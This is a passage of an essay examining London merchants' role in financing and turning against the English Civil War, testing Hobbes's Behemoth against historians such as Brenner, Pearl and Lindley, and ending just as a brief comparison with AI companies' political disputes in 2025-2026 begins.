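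Taxes did not immediately make Parliament's armies financially secure. Robinson, in *Horse Supply and the Development of the New Model Army, 1642-46*, accepts Crawshaw's finding that the finances of Essex's army were worse than ever in 1644. So Essex's infantry was better paid in autumn 1642, when it depended on gifts and loans, than his army was two years later, when Parliament had an assessment and an excise. By 1644 Parliament had more armies to pay, including the Scots', and it spent much of what it collected on repaying earlier loans.

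The records have gaps too. Lewis (1976), in *The Office of Ordnance and the Parliamentarian land forces 1642-1648*, studied the office that supplied Parliament's weapons and found that some of its books list what people were entitled to, not what they received. Other books are lost. Lewis also found that munitions cost little compared with soldiers' pay, so missing weapons accounts would not change the overall picture of the war's finances much.

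### How the King managed without the City

Charles fought for nearly four years without controlling London. At first he relied on gifts from the lords and gentlemen whom Hobbes mentions. The Earl of Worcester, one of the richest men in England, gave him more than £100,000 in 1642, about as much as Parliament asked of all the livery companies together.

The Queen went to the Netherlands in February 1642 to pawn jewels and buy arms, and came back a year later with weapons and money. In January 1643 the Oxford colleges gave up their silver plate, which the King's mint turned into coin. The plate weighed about 1,600 pounds. Giving it up was a great sacrifice for the colleges, but it would have made only about £4,800, enough to pay for an army as expensive as Essex's for little more than a day.

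Charles's finances then changed in much the same way as Parliament's. His commanders agreed with the gentlemen of each county on weekly "contributions", which were in practice a tax that soldiers collected. He took his enemies' estates, and from July 1643 he received the customs revenue of Bristol, one of England's largest ports. In 1644 he summoned his own Parliament to Oxford, where it approved a loan of £100,000 and an excise like the Westminster Parliament's.

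The King's soldiers also took what they needed. Coling reckoned that troops from the royalist garrisons at Oxford and Banbury had robbed him three times of goods coming from London, costing him at least £150, seven times what he and his mother had lent to Parliament. Plunder could feed a garrison for a while, but it frightened away traders whose goods the King might have taxed.

According to The Past's *The keys to victory*, Parliament "held most of the aces" in resources and still struggled to pay for the war. Charles had fewer resources and no lenders who could raise £100,000 in four days, but he kept fighting until 1646. A side could therefore both start and sustain a war without the City.

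It is harder to know what Parliament would have done if the City had refused it money. The Commons rejected the excise in March 1643 but passed it four months later, when the war was going badly, so members would vote for a hated tax if they were desperate enough. An empty treasury in September 1642 might have made them impose taxes sooner, or it might have made them come to terms with the King. We can't tell which from the accounts. But a new tax took months to assess and collect, while Essex's soldiers expected their pay every week. It is hard to see who except Londoners could have paid them in the weeks before and after Edgehill.

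## Which merchants and which towns took Parliament's side

Most of London's great overseas merchants whose allegiance historians can trace supported the King. Parliament's merchants were mostly newer men who traded with America, and its ordinary supporters in the City were shopkeepers and craftsmen. This is awkward for Hobbes, since if merchants rebel because of their profession, the great merchants, who lived most completely by buying and selling, should have been the keenest rebels.

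### How the City changed hands

Valerie Pearl's *London and the Outbreak of the Puritan Revolution* (1961) was the first detailed study of which side the City's merchants took. According to Manning's *The English Revolution and the transition from feudalism to capitalism* (1994), its main finding was that most of the biggest merchants, who dominated both the chartered companies and the City's government, were royalists. The parliamentarians were "merchants of the middle rank", who were wealthy but did not direct the companies.

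London came to fight for Parliament because its royalist rulers were replaced over about eight months. The King's opponents had already tried and failed to win control through Common Council elections. By late 1641 Charles had met some of the rich merchants' complaints, and the Battlefields Trust describes a growing understanding between leading citizens and the court. Then the elections of 21 December gave his opponents their majority. A royalist writer later complained that the new members took their seats before the usual date. This meant they were present on 31 December, when the King's messenger came to tell the Council about the disorder at Westminster. Downs mentions a rumour that the five members of Parliament hid in Isaac Pennington's house a few days later.

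According to The History of London's *London during the English Civil War*, the new majority still had to work under a royalist Lord Mayor, Sir Richard Gurney, who could dissolve the Common Council's meetings. Parliament removed that obstacle in August 1642 by replacing Gurney with Pennington. A year later Peter Heylyn, who wrote for a royalist newsbook, called the Common Council a third house of Parliament.

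Downs traces the picture of a uniformly parliamentarian London to Pearl's book, and also distrusts the word "allegiance" because people often acted for reasons that had little to do with choosing a side. Some of the Londoners who blocked the King's advance at Turnham Green in November 1642 were defending Parliament, but many wanted to protect their homes and families. Any count of royalists and parliamentarians has to assign such people to a side or leave them out.

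### Why privileged merchants had refused the King

Ashton (1979), in *The City and the Court*, concluded that the Crown had seriously alienated most of the City's leading men by 1640, which challenged the assumption that rich citizens were the King's natural allies. Ashton examined how these men dealt with James I, Charles I and their Parliaments, both as magistrates and as businessmen. The City's leaders resented the confiscation of the Ulster estates, ship money and the demands for loans.

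Pearl and Ashton can both be right, because a man could resent Charles in 1640 and still prefer him to Pennington in 1642. The aldermen controlled the City when they refused the King £100,000. Two years later the King's enemies had taken much of that control, which gave an alderman who cared about his own authority a new reason to want the King back.

In a 1993 review of Robert Brenner's work on the merchants for the London Review of Books, Perry Anderson describes how Charles's wartime demands for money had pushed the City's elite into an earlier alliance with the opposition in Parliament, between 1626 and 1629. Merchants stopped shipping goods in protest. Their quarrel with Charles soon faded because the companies and the Crown needed each other.

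Hobbes was therefore right that taxes could turn rich merchants against the King. But these merchants reconciled with him when the terms improved, which they would not have done if they were "naturally mortal enemies" of taxes, as Hobbes claimed.

### Brenner and the colonial merchants

Brenner set out his argument in a 1973 article and at much greater length in *Merchants and Revolution* (1993), which follows London's overseas traders from 1550 to 1653. According to Manning, Brenner examined 274 members of the merchant elite and could identify the allegiance of only 130. Of these, 78 (60 per cent) were royalists, 43 were parliamentarians and nine changed sides.

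The two sides would come out equal only if the other 144 had favoured Parliament by about 90 to 54, almost the reverse of the split among the rest. This is possible, because Parliament seized royalists' estates and kept accounts of what it took, so royalists may have left more traces in the records. More probably, many of the 144 avoided openly taking a side.

The merchants divided more sharply by trade than they did as a whole. The leading merchants of the Levant and East India companies were overwhelmingly royalist, the Merchant Adventurers were more evenly divided, and the colonial merchants were overwhelmingly parliamentarian. Most of the few Levant and East India men who backed Parliament also traded with America, but very few royalist merchants traded there.

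Brenner explains this by what each group needed from the Crown. A Levant merchant's profits depended on his company's royal monopoly, and the King depended on such merchants for customs revenue and loans. Gentles, in *A New Social Interpretation*, points out that the bargain suited the Crown because landowners were increasingly hard to tax, while a few rich importers handled a great deal of wealth.

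Trade with America was different because somebody had to pay for plantations before there was any tobacco to ship, and the established merchants disliked tying up their money for so long. Most had lost interest by about 1620, and Gentles adds that the failure of the Virginia Company, whose meetings Hobbes had attended, helped to put them off. Shopkeepers, ship's captains and domestic traders took their place. Many were the younger sons of minor gentry or prosperous farmers. The chartered companies excluded such men, however rich, because they admitted only "mere merchants", who did not also keep a shop or practise a craft. The tobacco trade had no such rule, and imports from the American colonies grew more than thirtyfold between 1622 and 1638.

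Maurice Thomson is Brenner's central example. He was born near London in about 1600, the eldest of five brothers, and went to Virginia in his teens, where he became a ship's captain and acquired land. He was back in London by his mid-twenties. Within a decade he was the biggest tobacco merchant in the Atlantic, with slave plantations in the Caribbean and a share in the New England fisheries. By the 1640s he and his partners were using enslaved people from West Africa to grow sugar on Barbados. They later sent ships into waters the East India Company regarded as its own.

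Thomson's circle also had powerful friends, including the Earl of Warwick, Lord Saye and Sele and other puritan noblemen who had founded colonies of their own. John Pym was one of Warwick's clients. When these peers called for a Parliament in September 1640, Thomson took a mass petition from London to the King at York. London sent four members to the Long Parliament, and Brenner links three of them to the same network. Once the war began, the colonial merchants took over much of Parliament's naval and financial administration, including the customs, and supplied at least sixty ships.

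They did not dominate the City for long. In the summer of 1643 they and their allies tried to raise a citizens' army that Essex would not control, but the plan collapsed when they quarrelled among themselves. More cautious domestic traders then ran the City until the army purged the Commons in December 1648.

### Shopkeepers and petitions

Brenner calls the colonial merchants only one part of the leadership of London's parliamentarians, who were mostly shopkeepers, sailors and craftsmen. Before writing *Popular Politics and Religion in Civil War London* (1997), Keith Lindley studied these people through the signatures on rival London petitions of 1641 and 1642.

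The royalist signatories were the richer men and the City's traditional rulers. They included twice as many overseas merchants as the parliamentarians did, which is close to Brenner's ratio. In the passages Manning quotes, Lindley describes the typical parliamentarian as a "more modestly prosperous domestic tradesman" who had his own house and shop and sold cloth or other goods. These tradesmen organised through their parishes, wards and livery companies.

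Signatures are a rough guide to what most Londoners thought, because people who sign petitions are more political than their neighbours, and some sign because a neighbour is watching. But Lindley's evidence on shopkeepers corrects *Persecutio Undecima*, which dismissed the puritan party as the "younger and meaner sort". The shopkeepers were less grand than the royalists, but far from poor.

Hobbes's charge is more plausible if "merchants" includes these men. He may have meant to include them, since elsewhere in *Behemoth* he groups together "men of trade or handicraft". A draper with a shop in Cheapside lived by private gain and had reason to resent taxes. But he had not grown "excessively rich", and he could not set the wages of the poor as a great clothier could. Hobbes describes rich men, and in London the rich more often sided with the King.

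### Objections to Brenner

Morrill, in *Conflict Probable or Inevitable*, welcomed the discovery of the colonial merchants but thought Brenner had studied too few kinds of rich Londoner. Overseas traders were becoming less dominant in the City as a whole. Their share of the aldermen fell from about two-thirds (25 of 38) between 1555 and 1570 to half (70 of 140) between 1600 and 1625. Morrill suspected that wealth and power were growing fastest among manufacturers and wholesalers who sold goods around the coast and inland. Brenner also gave no evidence that power had shifted from one group of overseas merchants to another on the Common Council, which is a serious gap because that was the body that changed sides in December 1641.

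Morrill also suspected that Ashton had the better explanation of how merchants and the Crown fell out, though he admitted he had read little of the evidence both historians used. On this view, Brenner reduces each merchant to his trade and his dealings with the Crown, and leaves out his parish, family and beliefs.

Religion matters most here, because the colonial merchants and their noble friends were nearly all puritans. Trade and religion both inclined them toward Parliament, so we cannot tell from a list of who traded where which of the two made them parliamentarians. To separate the two, a historian would need to find puritans who held company privileges and colonial merchants who disliked puritanism. The Levant and East India merchants who backed Parliament may not settle the question, because although most of them also traded with America, they may also have been the puritans in their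 companies.

Anderson thought Brenner's book was the most powerful social explanation of the monarchy's collapse, but doubted its account of religion. The Scottish and Irish rebellions that set off the crisis were both partly religious. Most landowners who fought for Parliament had no connection with Thomson's circle and no influence over London crowds. Anderson also asked why the colonial merchants' more conservative opponents so easily took control of the streets after 1643 if the colonial merchants had such good links with ordinary shopkeepers.

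The colonial merchants also disagreed among themselves. History Today's *Merchants and Revolution* contrasts Thomson with the London MP Samuel Vassall, who made his fortune trading with Massachusetts. Vassall became a leader of the Presbyterians, who wanted a single national church without bishops, while Thomson was one of the Independents, who wanted congregations to govern themselves. American trade may have led both men to side with Parliament in 1642, but it cannot explain why they wanted different things from victory.

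Brenner had an answer to the argument from religion. By the summer of 1641, he said, nearly all landowners were glad to be rid of the King's worst policies, and they split afterwards because some feared the London crowds more than they feared Charles. Men who had recently disliked the bishops began to see them as a support for the social order. He thought religion became so important that autumn partly because it was also a way of arguing about popular unrest. This is plausible for some royalists. It would be more convincing if Brenner could also point to parliamentarians who liked bishops but gave them up to please the crowd, and Anderson doubted there were any.

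He also replied to his critics more generally. He accepted that older attempts to explain the war by social class had failed, but denied that this left the conflict "without social foundations". His reply is fair, but it leaves open whether the war had such foundations.

About twenty historians met in Sheffield in November 2023 to reconsider Brenner's work after fifty years. Leng reports in *Reflections Upon 'Merchant politics, capitalism and the English Revolution'* that some of them thought the Civil War was a distraction from Brenner's account of how capitalism began. They were more willing to praise the links he found between the crisis in England, the colonies and the slave trade. His description of who the merchants were has lasted better than his explanation of the war.

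### Three trading towns

*Behemoth* also accuses the "other great towns of trade". But England's main ports leaned different ways, which suggests that commerce itself did not make a town rebellious.

Newcastle, which supplied coal to London, was royalist for the first part of the war. Howell shows in *Newcastle and the Nation* that a small group of merchants governed the town. All 28 of its mayors between 1600 and 1640 belonged to the town's Merchant Adventurers, and 26 of them also belonged to the Hostmen, the company that controlled the coal trade. Royal charters protected both the coal monopoly and the group's control of the town. When more than 700 townsmen petitioned the King in 1633, after a riot against the group, the royal government supported the group.

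Newcastle's privileged merchants were not obedient to the King, although the town so far looks like a smaller version of Brenner's London. They joined their local opponents to try to avoid ship money after the first two levies. In 1639 Charles warned the town not to choose a "factious or seditiously affected person" as mayor, and it elected Robert Bewick, a puritan and a member of the ring. The mood turned against puritans the next year, when a Scottish army occupied Newcastle and people blamed the Scots' local sympathisers. In October 1642 the King ordered the town to make Sir John Marley mayor. Parliament installed its own mayor in 1645, after its Scottish allies had captured the town. A core of office-holders worked with every regime in turn, and Howell suggests that they cared most about keeping the town running and its liberties intact.

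Bristol's merchants and shopkeepers had long quarrelled. The town's Society of Merchant Venturers claimed the sole right to trade overseas from the port and tried to keep retailers and craftsmen out. Many of the Society's members sat on the town's governing body, according to Discovering Bristol's *The organisation of trade in Bristol*. Manning quotes a puritan minister of the time who wrote that "the wealthy and powerful men" favoured the King and the "middle rank" did not.

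Sacks's *The Widening Gate* gives a reason to be cautious about taking that as support for Brenner. As a student, Sacks used printed books to work out how Bristol divided in the civil war, but when he read the manuscripts he found that these divisions were "illusory". His firmest evidence of colonial traders in radical politics comes from 1654, when conservative merchants won the parliamentary election and the losers protested. Many of the protesters traded with America, and some had supported Parliament in the war. But the war had begun twelve years earlier, and trade with America had grown quickly since then, so the protest may not show which side colonial traders took at the start.

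In 1642 Bristol's rulers mostly wanted to stay out of the war. According to My Thornbury, the council said its members were "in love and amity one with another" while it repaired the town's gates. Parliament's troops moved on the town that December, and the royalists took it the following July. England's great Atlantic port thus served both sides, and neither waited for its merchants to decide. Lynch argues in *For King and for Parliament* that Bristol's workshops and supplies kept the King in the war after the royalists took it.

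Hull mattered because the King had stored a huge quantity of weapons there for his war against the Scots. British History Online's *Historical Collections* records that after Parliament disbanded the garrison, the townsmen looked after the arms themselves. Early in 1642 Charles sent the Earl of Newcastle to take charge, and the mayor and aldermen refused to receive him. Parliament then sent Sir John Hotham, who also found the gates shut, according to GENUKI's *A History of Hull*. Hotham got in, and in April he refused to admit the King. Hull's defiance was therefore the act of a governor sent by Parliament, with soldiers from the surrounding county, after the town's own rulers had tried to keep both sides out.

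Fear explains these towns' choices better than trade does. A merchant with a warehouse full of goods had good reason to want the fighting to happen somewhere else, and the side a town ended up on often depended on whose soldiers arrived first. Baxter's claim about the cloth-making towns is more convincing than Hobbes's about the "great towns of trade", because Baxter was describing a kind of industry and the people who worked in it, while Hobbes's towns had little in common except their ships.

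### Did merchants admire the Dutch?

Hobbes thought these towns wanted a Dutch form of government because they hoped it would bring Dutch wealth. London's radicals of 1641 and 1642 demanded changes to the City's constitution and the abolition of bishops, but neither demand required abolishing the monarchy.

The best evidence of what parliamentarian merchants thought about the Dutch comes from the years after Charles's execution, when Thomson and his friends had more influence over trade policy than ever. In Anderson's account, the new republic offered the Dutch a political union, and went to war with them in 1652 because they would not stop competing for trade. The colonial merchants profited from this aggressive policy. Their attempt to take over Dutch trade suggests that they may still have envied the Dutch, but they wanted the profits more than they wanted Dutch institutions.

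Admiration for the Dutch republic would have given a merchant reason to side with Parliament in 1642 only if he thought Parliament meant to abolish the monarchy, and hardly anyone thought so then. Thomson's circle supported the English republic once the army had created it, but that is weak evidence that they had wanted one all along. Hobbes wrote after both the republic and the war with the Dutch, and he may have inferred the motives of 1642 from later events.

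### Privilege and loyalty

If Brenner is right, a merchant's politics depended less on his being a merchant than on what the Crown did for him. A Levant trader could lose his monopoly if the King fell. A tobacco trader had no royal monopoly to lose, and a new government might let him into the trades the companies had closed to him. Both looked after their own profits, as Hobbes said merchants do, but this put them on opposite sides.

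It also weakens Hobbes's claim that merchants did not understand their own interest. The Levant and East India merchants seem to have understood that they needed a sovereign to protect their wealth. Thomson's friends took a risk by backing Parliament, and for a few years they were on the winning side.

The pattern is only a tendency, because a monopoly gave merchants a reason to want the Crown to survive but did not ensure that they would give it money or obey it. The Merchant Adventurers had a royal monopoly and were still divided. Newcastle's coal merchants relied on the Crown to suppress their rivals, yet defied it over ship money in the same decade. The City's privileged merchants refused Charles money when he most needed it, and firmly supported him only when his opponents threatened the merchants' own position.

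Not all merchants outside the companies objected to privilege. The Levellers, a radical movement of the later 1640s, did object, and called freedom to trade overseas an Englishman's "birthright". But in Newcastle the Dawson family, who had roots in the reform movement of the 1630s, rose to power after Parliament's victory and widened the ruling group just enough to include themselves and their supporters. They then defended its monopoly as stubbornly as their predecessors had.

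The colonial merchants did much the same on a larger scale. They had managed without the King's protection when they had to, but under the republic they helped run the customs and the navy, forced their way into the East India trade and sent their goods to the Levant under naval escort. Leng points out that they had argued for freer trade and defended English liberties while shipping indentured servants to the colonies, and that the republic's warships secured the Caribbean plantations where slavery took hold.

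## What happened to the City after it had paid for the war

A also says that merchants are usually "the first to repent, deceived by them that command their strength", a claim that is easier to check than the one about taxes. If A is right, the City should have turned against the war early and then found that it could not control the soldiers it had paid for. This can be tested against four episodes between 1642 and 1660. The City failed to get what it wanted in the first three and succeeded in the fourth.

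### The peace campaign of 1642 and 1643

Hobbes says little about the first episode. B describes London in the war's first year as "wholly at the Parliament's devotion". A mentions only that in 1643 Parliament condemned some gentlemen for accepting the King's commission to raise men in the City, and executed a few of them.

Many Londoners wanted peace within weeks of the King's retreat from Turnham Green. *Making Peace in the English Civil Wars* describes petitions from December 1642 for an immediate end to the fighting. Crowds gathered at Haberdashers' Hall, where Parliament's committee for raising money met, and later at the Guildhall during a meeting of the Common Council. The unrest helped the members of both Houses who wanted to negotiate, and Parliament drew up terms to send to the King at Oxford.

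The Common Council sent its own deputation to Charles late that month. According to *A third house of parliament* (2026), a chapter of Downs's later book on wartime London, he responded by calling for the arrest of seven leading Londoners, including Isaac Pennington, the Lord Mayor. The accused men and their allies in Parliament used his demand to rally support. Over the next few months they demanded new loans, raised auxiliary regiments and fortified the capital. The official talks also failed. Pym's supporters had insisted that Charles abolish bishops and give up control of the militia, and by mid-April Parliament had recalled its negotiators.

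The campaign revived in the summer. On 7 August 1643 the Commons voted down six peace proposals from the Lords. The next day several hundred women with white ribbons in their hats surrounded Parliament, as Past Tense's *Today in London's herstory* (2019) recounts. They said the war was causing untold deaths and ruining the livelihoods of thousands.

Some of this fits Hobbes, since the crowd's choice of Haberdashers' Hall suggests that the cost of the war was part of the grievance. But people can only repent of a rebellion they first encouraged, and many of these people may never have wanted it. Thomas Povey, who became a merchant and promoter of colonies in the 1650s, published an anonymous pamphlet in February 1643 that urged a settlement while the two armies were evenly matched. He declined to say which side had been right to fight. At least three parliamentarian pamphlets attacked him,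 but he was not a rebel who had changed his mind.

No general had deceived the City, either. In the winter of 1642 Essex's soldiers needed London's money every week, so the City had more influence over the war than it ever had again. Pennington and his allies, who controlled the Common Council, used that influence to keep the war going. A citizen who had lent £50 and now wanted peace could not use his loan to press for it, because he had already handed over the money and other men spoke for the City.

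### The surrender of 1647

By the summer of 1646 the King had lost, and many Londoners asked why they should keep paying for an army. The History of London's *Towards the second Civil War* notes that the City's militia was paid regularly while the New Model Army went unpaid. A Scottish army, which had fought as Parliament's ally, still occupied part of the north. The Scots went home after Londoners lent £200,000 to pay them to leave. In March 1647 the City asked Parliament to disband the New Model too, and Parliament ordered that it be reduced.

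The soldiers refused to disband. Hobbes blames Oliver Cromwell and his son-in-law Henry Ireton, who he says spread a rumour that Parliament meant to cheat the men of their back pay and send them to die in Ireland. Even without a rumour, the soldiers had a strong reason to stay together, because they would have had no means of collecting their wages once they went home.

By this time the City's rulers had certainly repented, though this reflected a change of leaders as well as a change of mind. Gentles (1983) argues in *The Struggle for London in the Second Civil War* that they hated the army and were working to put Charles back on his throne, and that most of the City's people agreed with them. The army's supporters in London were mainly artisans and tradesmen, many of whom were not citizens, and people in the suburbs.

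Hobbes describes that summer as a contest for control of the London militia. In May Parliament gave control to a committee of citizens. The Independents in the Commons later transferred it to men friendlier to the army, and on 26 July a crowd of apprentices and disbanded soldiers forced Parliament to return it to the committee. The Speakers of both Houses fled to the army with some of the members. The Londoners manned their fortifications and raised their own force, whose officers were eager to fight.

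The New Model advanced to Hounslow Heath, ten miles away. Hobbes says "a treacherous officer" in Southwark then let some of its soldiers through the defences, and they marched as far as London Bridge. The aldermen then surrendered the militia, the forts and the Tower, and disbanded their new force. On 6 August the New Model's general, Sir Thomas Fairfax, led his men into London to the sound of bells. *An Army so Provoked?* describes the soldiers as unarmed, decked with laurel and unwelcome to many residents. Hobbes says the army's supporters in Parliament soon pulled down the fortifications and imprisoned the Lord Mayor.

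The traitor Hobbes describes may not have acted alone, since Southwark was a suburb and the army was popular in the suburbs. Hobbes also reports that the victors separated Southwark's militia from the City's, which people in Southwark may already have wanted.

The City lost control because paying for an army gave it influence only while the army depended on the City's next payment, as Essex's did in the autumn of 1642. By 1647 London's 1642 loans gave it no influence over the New Model Army, which was supposed to be paid from a national tax. When the tax fell short, the soldiers took food and lodging from householders without paying, a practice called free quarter.

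The City still could hold back its share of the tax, and it did. In November 1647 Fairfax told the Lord Mayor, in *A Letter From His Excellency Sir Tho: Fairfax*, that he was sending Colonel John Hewson with a thousand foot soldiers to live in the City until the money came in. He complained of the City's "long and obstinate withholding" and said he had so far kept his men out to protect its trade, and the surrounding districts had borne the burden instead. Hewson was to lodge his men, as far as he could, only with people listed as owing tax.

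The refusal gave Fairfax a reason to bring soldiers in, but his letter also shows that the City's money still mattered to him. He feared that if Londoners got away with paying late, the rest of the country would follow their example.

### Whether short sight explains the surrender

B finds it strange that the aldermen yielded so quickly when they had their own army. A replies that he would have been surprised if they hadn't, because rich traders see only "their present profit" and the very thought of plunder stuns them.

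Hobbes's speaker A uses the merchants' short sight to explain both their rebellion in 1642 and their submission in 1647. The same trait can produce these opposite acts, because a man who sees only the nearest danger will resist the King when that danger is a tax and give in to the army when it is a soldier at his door.

Fear of plunder alone does not explain why the City surrendered in 1647, because it had resisted the King in November 1642. His army had come about as close as Hounslow, and Londoners were frightened then too, but the trained bands marched out to stop it. The military position explains the difference better than the merchants' character does. In 1642 Essex's army had come back to fight beside the trained bands, and the City's leaders wanted to resist. In 1647 the enemy was Parliament's best army, and it already had men at London Bridge.

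Yet A also thinks the aldermen chose wisely. If they had fought and lost, he could also have said that they were blind to the danger. His theory can explain whatever the merchants did, so their surrender isn't evidence for it.

His belief that obeying the King would have preserved the merchants' wealth is more reasonable, though Charles's seizure of bullion at the Tower suggests it would not have been entirely safe. A could answer that the loan Charles extracted was small compared with the cost of the war. But one merchant could not have prevented the war by obeying. His wealth would have been safe only if most other people had obeyed too, and even a far-sighted man in 1642 could not ensure that.

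The word "deceived" doesn't fit 1647 well, because the army wrote to the Lord Mayor and aldermen and demanded the City outright. In Hobbes's own account, the captains of the City's force were ready to obey orders, and only the officer in Southwark betrayed anyone.

It fits the following year better. In the summer of 1648 royalists rose in Kent and Essex, a Scottish army invaded on the King's behalf, and the City did nothing to help them. B thinks the Londoners could easily have overpowered Parliament and perhaps Fairfax too. A replies that "the city was never good at venturing". Gentles gives much of the credit for this to Philip Skippon, who had taken command of the City's forces in 1642 and later became major-general of the New Model's infantry. In 1647 every faction on Parliament's side still thought well of him, and it became clear only in the late spring of 1648 that he stood with the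 revolutionaries. His agents stored weapons and horses at an inn in Coleman Street, and he kept London on Parliament's side against the wishes of most of its rulers. Of all the people in these episodes, Skippon comes closest to Hobbes's description of a man who commanded the City's strength and used it against the City's wishes, though Hobbes does not mention him here.

### The army takes the money, December 1648

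The army won the second war, and late in 1648 it moved on London to stop Parliament from making a treaty with the King. It also wanted money from the City. On 1 December the House of Commons heard a letter that Fairfax had sent to the Lord Mayor and noted the "great Arrears" the City owed.

A week later, two days after soldiers had expelled the army's opponents from the Commons, Fairfax told the Lord Mayor in *A Letter Of His Excellency Thomas Lord Fairfax* that the City owed nearly £100,000 in unpaid tax. He had asked for an advance of £40,000 against it, and the City had delayed for a week and then refused. At the rate Parliament had set for the New Model in 1645, £40,000 was about three weeks' pay. Fairfax said that people in the counties had been feeding and housing his soldiers largely because Londoners would not pay their share. He had therefore ordered a colonel to seize the public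 money kept in three of the livery companies' halls. If the City paid at once, he would leave the money alone and withdraw his men.

The soldiers came on Saturday 9 December. A pamphlet printed that month, *A Letter From The Lord Mayor, aldermans, and Common Council*, describes how they placed four small cannon in Blackfriars and put some companies in St Paul's. Others, including some of Hewson's men, searched Weavers' Hall, found about £30,000 and took it to Whitehall in five carts. The Common Council met the same day. It chose a committee to discuss the money with Fairfax and agreed to supply a bed, a bolster, a pair of sheets and two blankets for every two of his soldiers.

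The pamphlet also explains that the £30,000 came from a fund Parliament had at last set aside to repay lenders to whom it owed £10 or less. These people of modest means had lent on the public faith some years earlier, and many had since fallen into poverty. The £30,000 would have repaid at least three thousand of them. So the army paid its soldiers with money that belonged by rights to some of the people who had first paid for the war. This admission is more believable because the writer plainly favours the army and even predicts that these lenders will now get their money sooner.

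Force made the City pay. Its own officers collected the tax, and they sometimes delayed when it suited them. City of London's *By the Major*, an order from a Lord Mayor of the period, required them to hand over whatever they had collected and name everyone who still owed. Gentles found a later account of what London had left unpaid between 1645 and 1656. The total was only £30,751, and less than a third of that dated from before the end of March 1649. If Fairfax's figure of nearly £100,000 was right, the City eventually paid about nine-tenths of it.

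Hobbes leaves out the seizure, although it would have been his best example of merchants who had lost control of an army. He says that "fanatics" in the City, with the army's support, then packed a new Common Council and gave any forty of its members power over the mayor. The History of London's *London during the Commonwealth (1649-1653)* confirms that new rules barred two-thirds of the old council from re-election and that republicans replaced them. The new council petitioned for justice against the King. Hobbes says that Robert Tichborne, "the mayor", delivered the petition, but the Lord Mayor was Abraham Reynardson, who had helped the Merchant Taylors with their Irish loan.

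B says later that without the City the Rump could never have "murdered the King". The petition for the King's trial is the best evidence for that, but the army had largely created the council that sent it. The earlier council, which had refused Fairfax his £40,000, would hardly have asked for a trial.

### Monck and the gates, 1659 to 1660

Eleven years later the City refused to pay again. England had been at war with Spain since 1655, and De Krey's *London and the Restoration, 1659-1683* describes the results as scarce money, expensive food and heavy losses of ships. Any government would have found it hard to collect taxes in these conditions. The army was also short of pay. In April 1659 its officers petitioned Richard Cromwell, who had succeeded his father as Lord Protector. Larminie (2022) recounts in *A month in politics* that they insisted they were not "a Mercenary Army" but also pleaded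 the army's "crying necessities". Within weeks they had overthrown him and recalled the Rump, which they threw out again in October.

The officers who then took power could not pay their men because, by Hobbes's account, they had neither the authority nor the strength to raise taxes. Their best troops, under General John Lambert, went north to face George Monck, who commanded the army in Scotland and had come out in support of the Rump. Lambert's men had no money and lived on free quarter, which made the northern counties hate them. The soldiers eventually deserted him. The officers were also afraid to send soldiers from London against a rising in the west, because the City might revolt.

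The City's apprentices were already fighting the soldiers. *Praeludiary weapons* describes how they used football games as cover for brawls. They mocked Hewson, whose men had helped to empty Weavers' Hall, as a blind cobbler.

The Rump returned on 26 December. Monck congratulated it on regaining its "just and lawfull authority", according to History of Parliament's *Exiting the English Republic, part 1* (2020), which calls his real position at this point a mystery. He marched south with a small army. Hobbes says the Scots had given him a sum "not great, but enough for his purpose", so he did not need the City's help to reach London.

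By then the City was refusing to pay taxes, urging other towns to do the same and preparing to defend itself. De Krey explains that many of its aldermen and councilmen saw the Rump as a clique of ageing politicians who had no right to govern and no respect for the City's charter. They also feared the religious sects that the army protected. Hobbes gives a political reason too, saying that the citizens wanted a freely elected Parliament and would not "give their money to their enemies". This explains the City's refusal better than a natural hatred of taxes does.

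The Rump had its own soldiers to pay, and it wanted the City's share of a tax of £100,000 a month for six months. *Samuel Pepys' Diary 1660 February* records on 3 February that the soldiers in London were "all quiet upon promise of pay". When the City refused to contribute, the Rump turned to Monck.

The House of Commons journal for 9 February records orders for Monck to occupy the City and arrest eleven men, one of them an alderman. The Council of State, the Rump's executive, had wanted him to take the City's gates off their hinges, but the House voted to have the gates destroyed. That afternoon the members heard a letter from Monck, written at the Guildhall, and replied by repeating the order. Then they declared the Common Council void and chose a committee to plan a new one. Pepys's entry for *Thursday 9 February 1659/60* reports that Monck had locked up many of the Common Council and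 meant to carry out the rest of his orders.

In 1660, as in 1648, the City had refused to pay, soldiers had come in, and the government was about to purge its council. But Monck changed sides. Hobbes says that after breaking down the gates he told the Rump the work was "much against his nature" and reminded it how well the City had served Parliament in the war. He then joined the City in calling for a free Parliament and brought back the members the army had expelled in 1648. They called new elections, and the next Parliament invited Charles II to return.

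### Why the refusal worked in 1660

In 1647 and 1648 the City was withholding money from a united army with a capable general. The soldiers had their own quarrel with the City over pay, and they could live off the counties while they waited. In 1660 the City was withholding money from politicians who depended on General Monck. They had just given him reason to resent them by making him only one of several commissioners in charge of the army, which B thinks was foolishly stingy. The army had also split, and Lambert's part had already fallen apart for lack of pay.

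The City also had more people on its side in 1660. In 1648, Fairfax could tell the Lord Mayor that the counties were suffering because London would not pay. But when Monck marched south, people all along his route petitioned him for a free Parliament, which the City wanted too. The Rump could not easily make up the City's share by taxing them, because they also wanted the Rump gone.

Even so, refusing to pay the tax did not protect the City. It weakened the Rump, but Monck's soldiers still broke the gates, and if he had stayed loyal, the Rump would probably have got its money. Hobbes believed that Monck had intended to restore the King from the start and had hidden his plan until he was safely in London. If so, the quarrel over the tax gave him a good moment to act but did not change his mind. If he was still undecided, the refusal may have mattered more, because he could either stay with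 a government that had no money and few supporters or join a city that could help pay his men.

Merchants alone could not have made that choice for the City. De Krey estimates that London had 800 to 1,000 active merchants by mid-century, while about 20,000 resident freemen could vote in Common Council elections. Rich merchants still had great influence as aldermen, who had to be worth at least £10,000. But the journal describes only one of the eleven men on the arrest list as a merchant, and another as a grocer.

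Charles II entered London on 29 May 1660, and Monck then had to disband the army. The Cromwell Association's *Cromwell's Whelps* cites an estimate that this cost £835,819, not counting the forces in Ireland, Dunkirk and elsewhere. That would have paid the New Model Army for more than fifteen months at the 1645 rate. The government planned to raise the money from monthly assessments, a poll tax and the Crown's own revenue. In 1647 Parliament had tried to send most of its soldiers home without paying all it owed them, and they had marched on London. In 1660 the soldiers were paid and went home, as the Scots had done when London paid for their departure in 1646.

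## How AI companies have acted in recent political conflicts

In 2025 and 2026, American AI companies clashed with governments and with one another over military contracts, elections and regulation. The parties used lawsuits, votes and negotiated agreements. None of the disputes was about who ruled the country, and no company funded one claimant to power against another. The disputes are therefore weak evidence of what a rich company would do in a crisis like that of 1642, but better evidence of how these companies behave when a government threatens their business or their principles.

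### Income and promises

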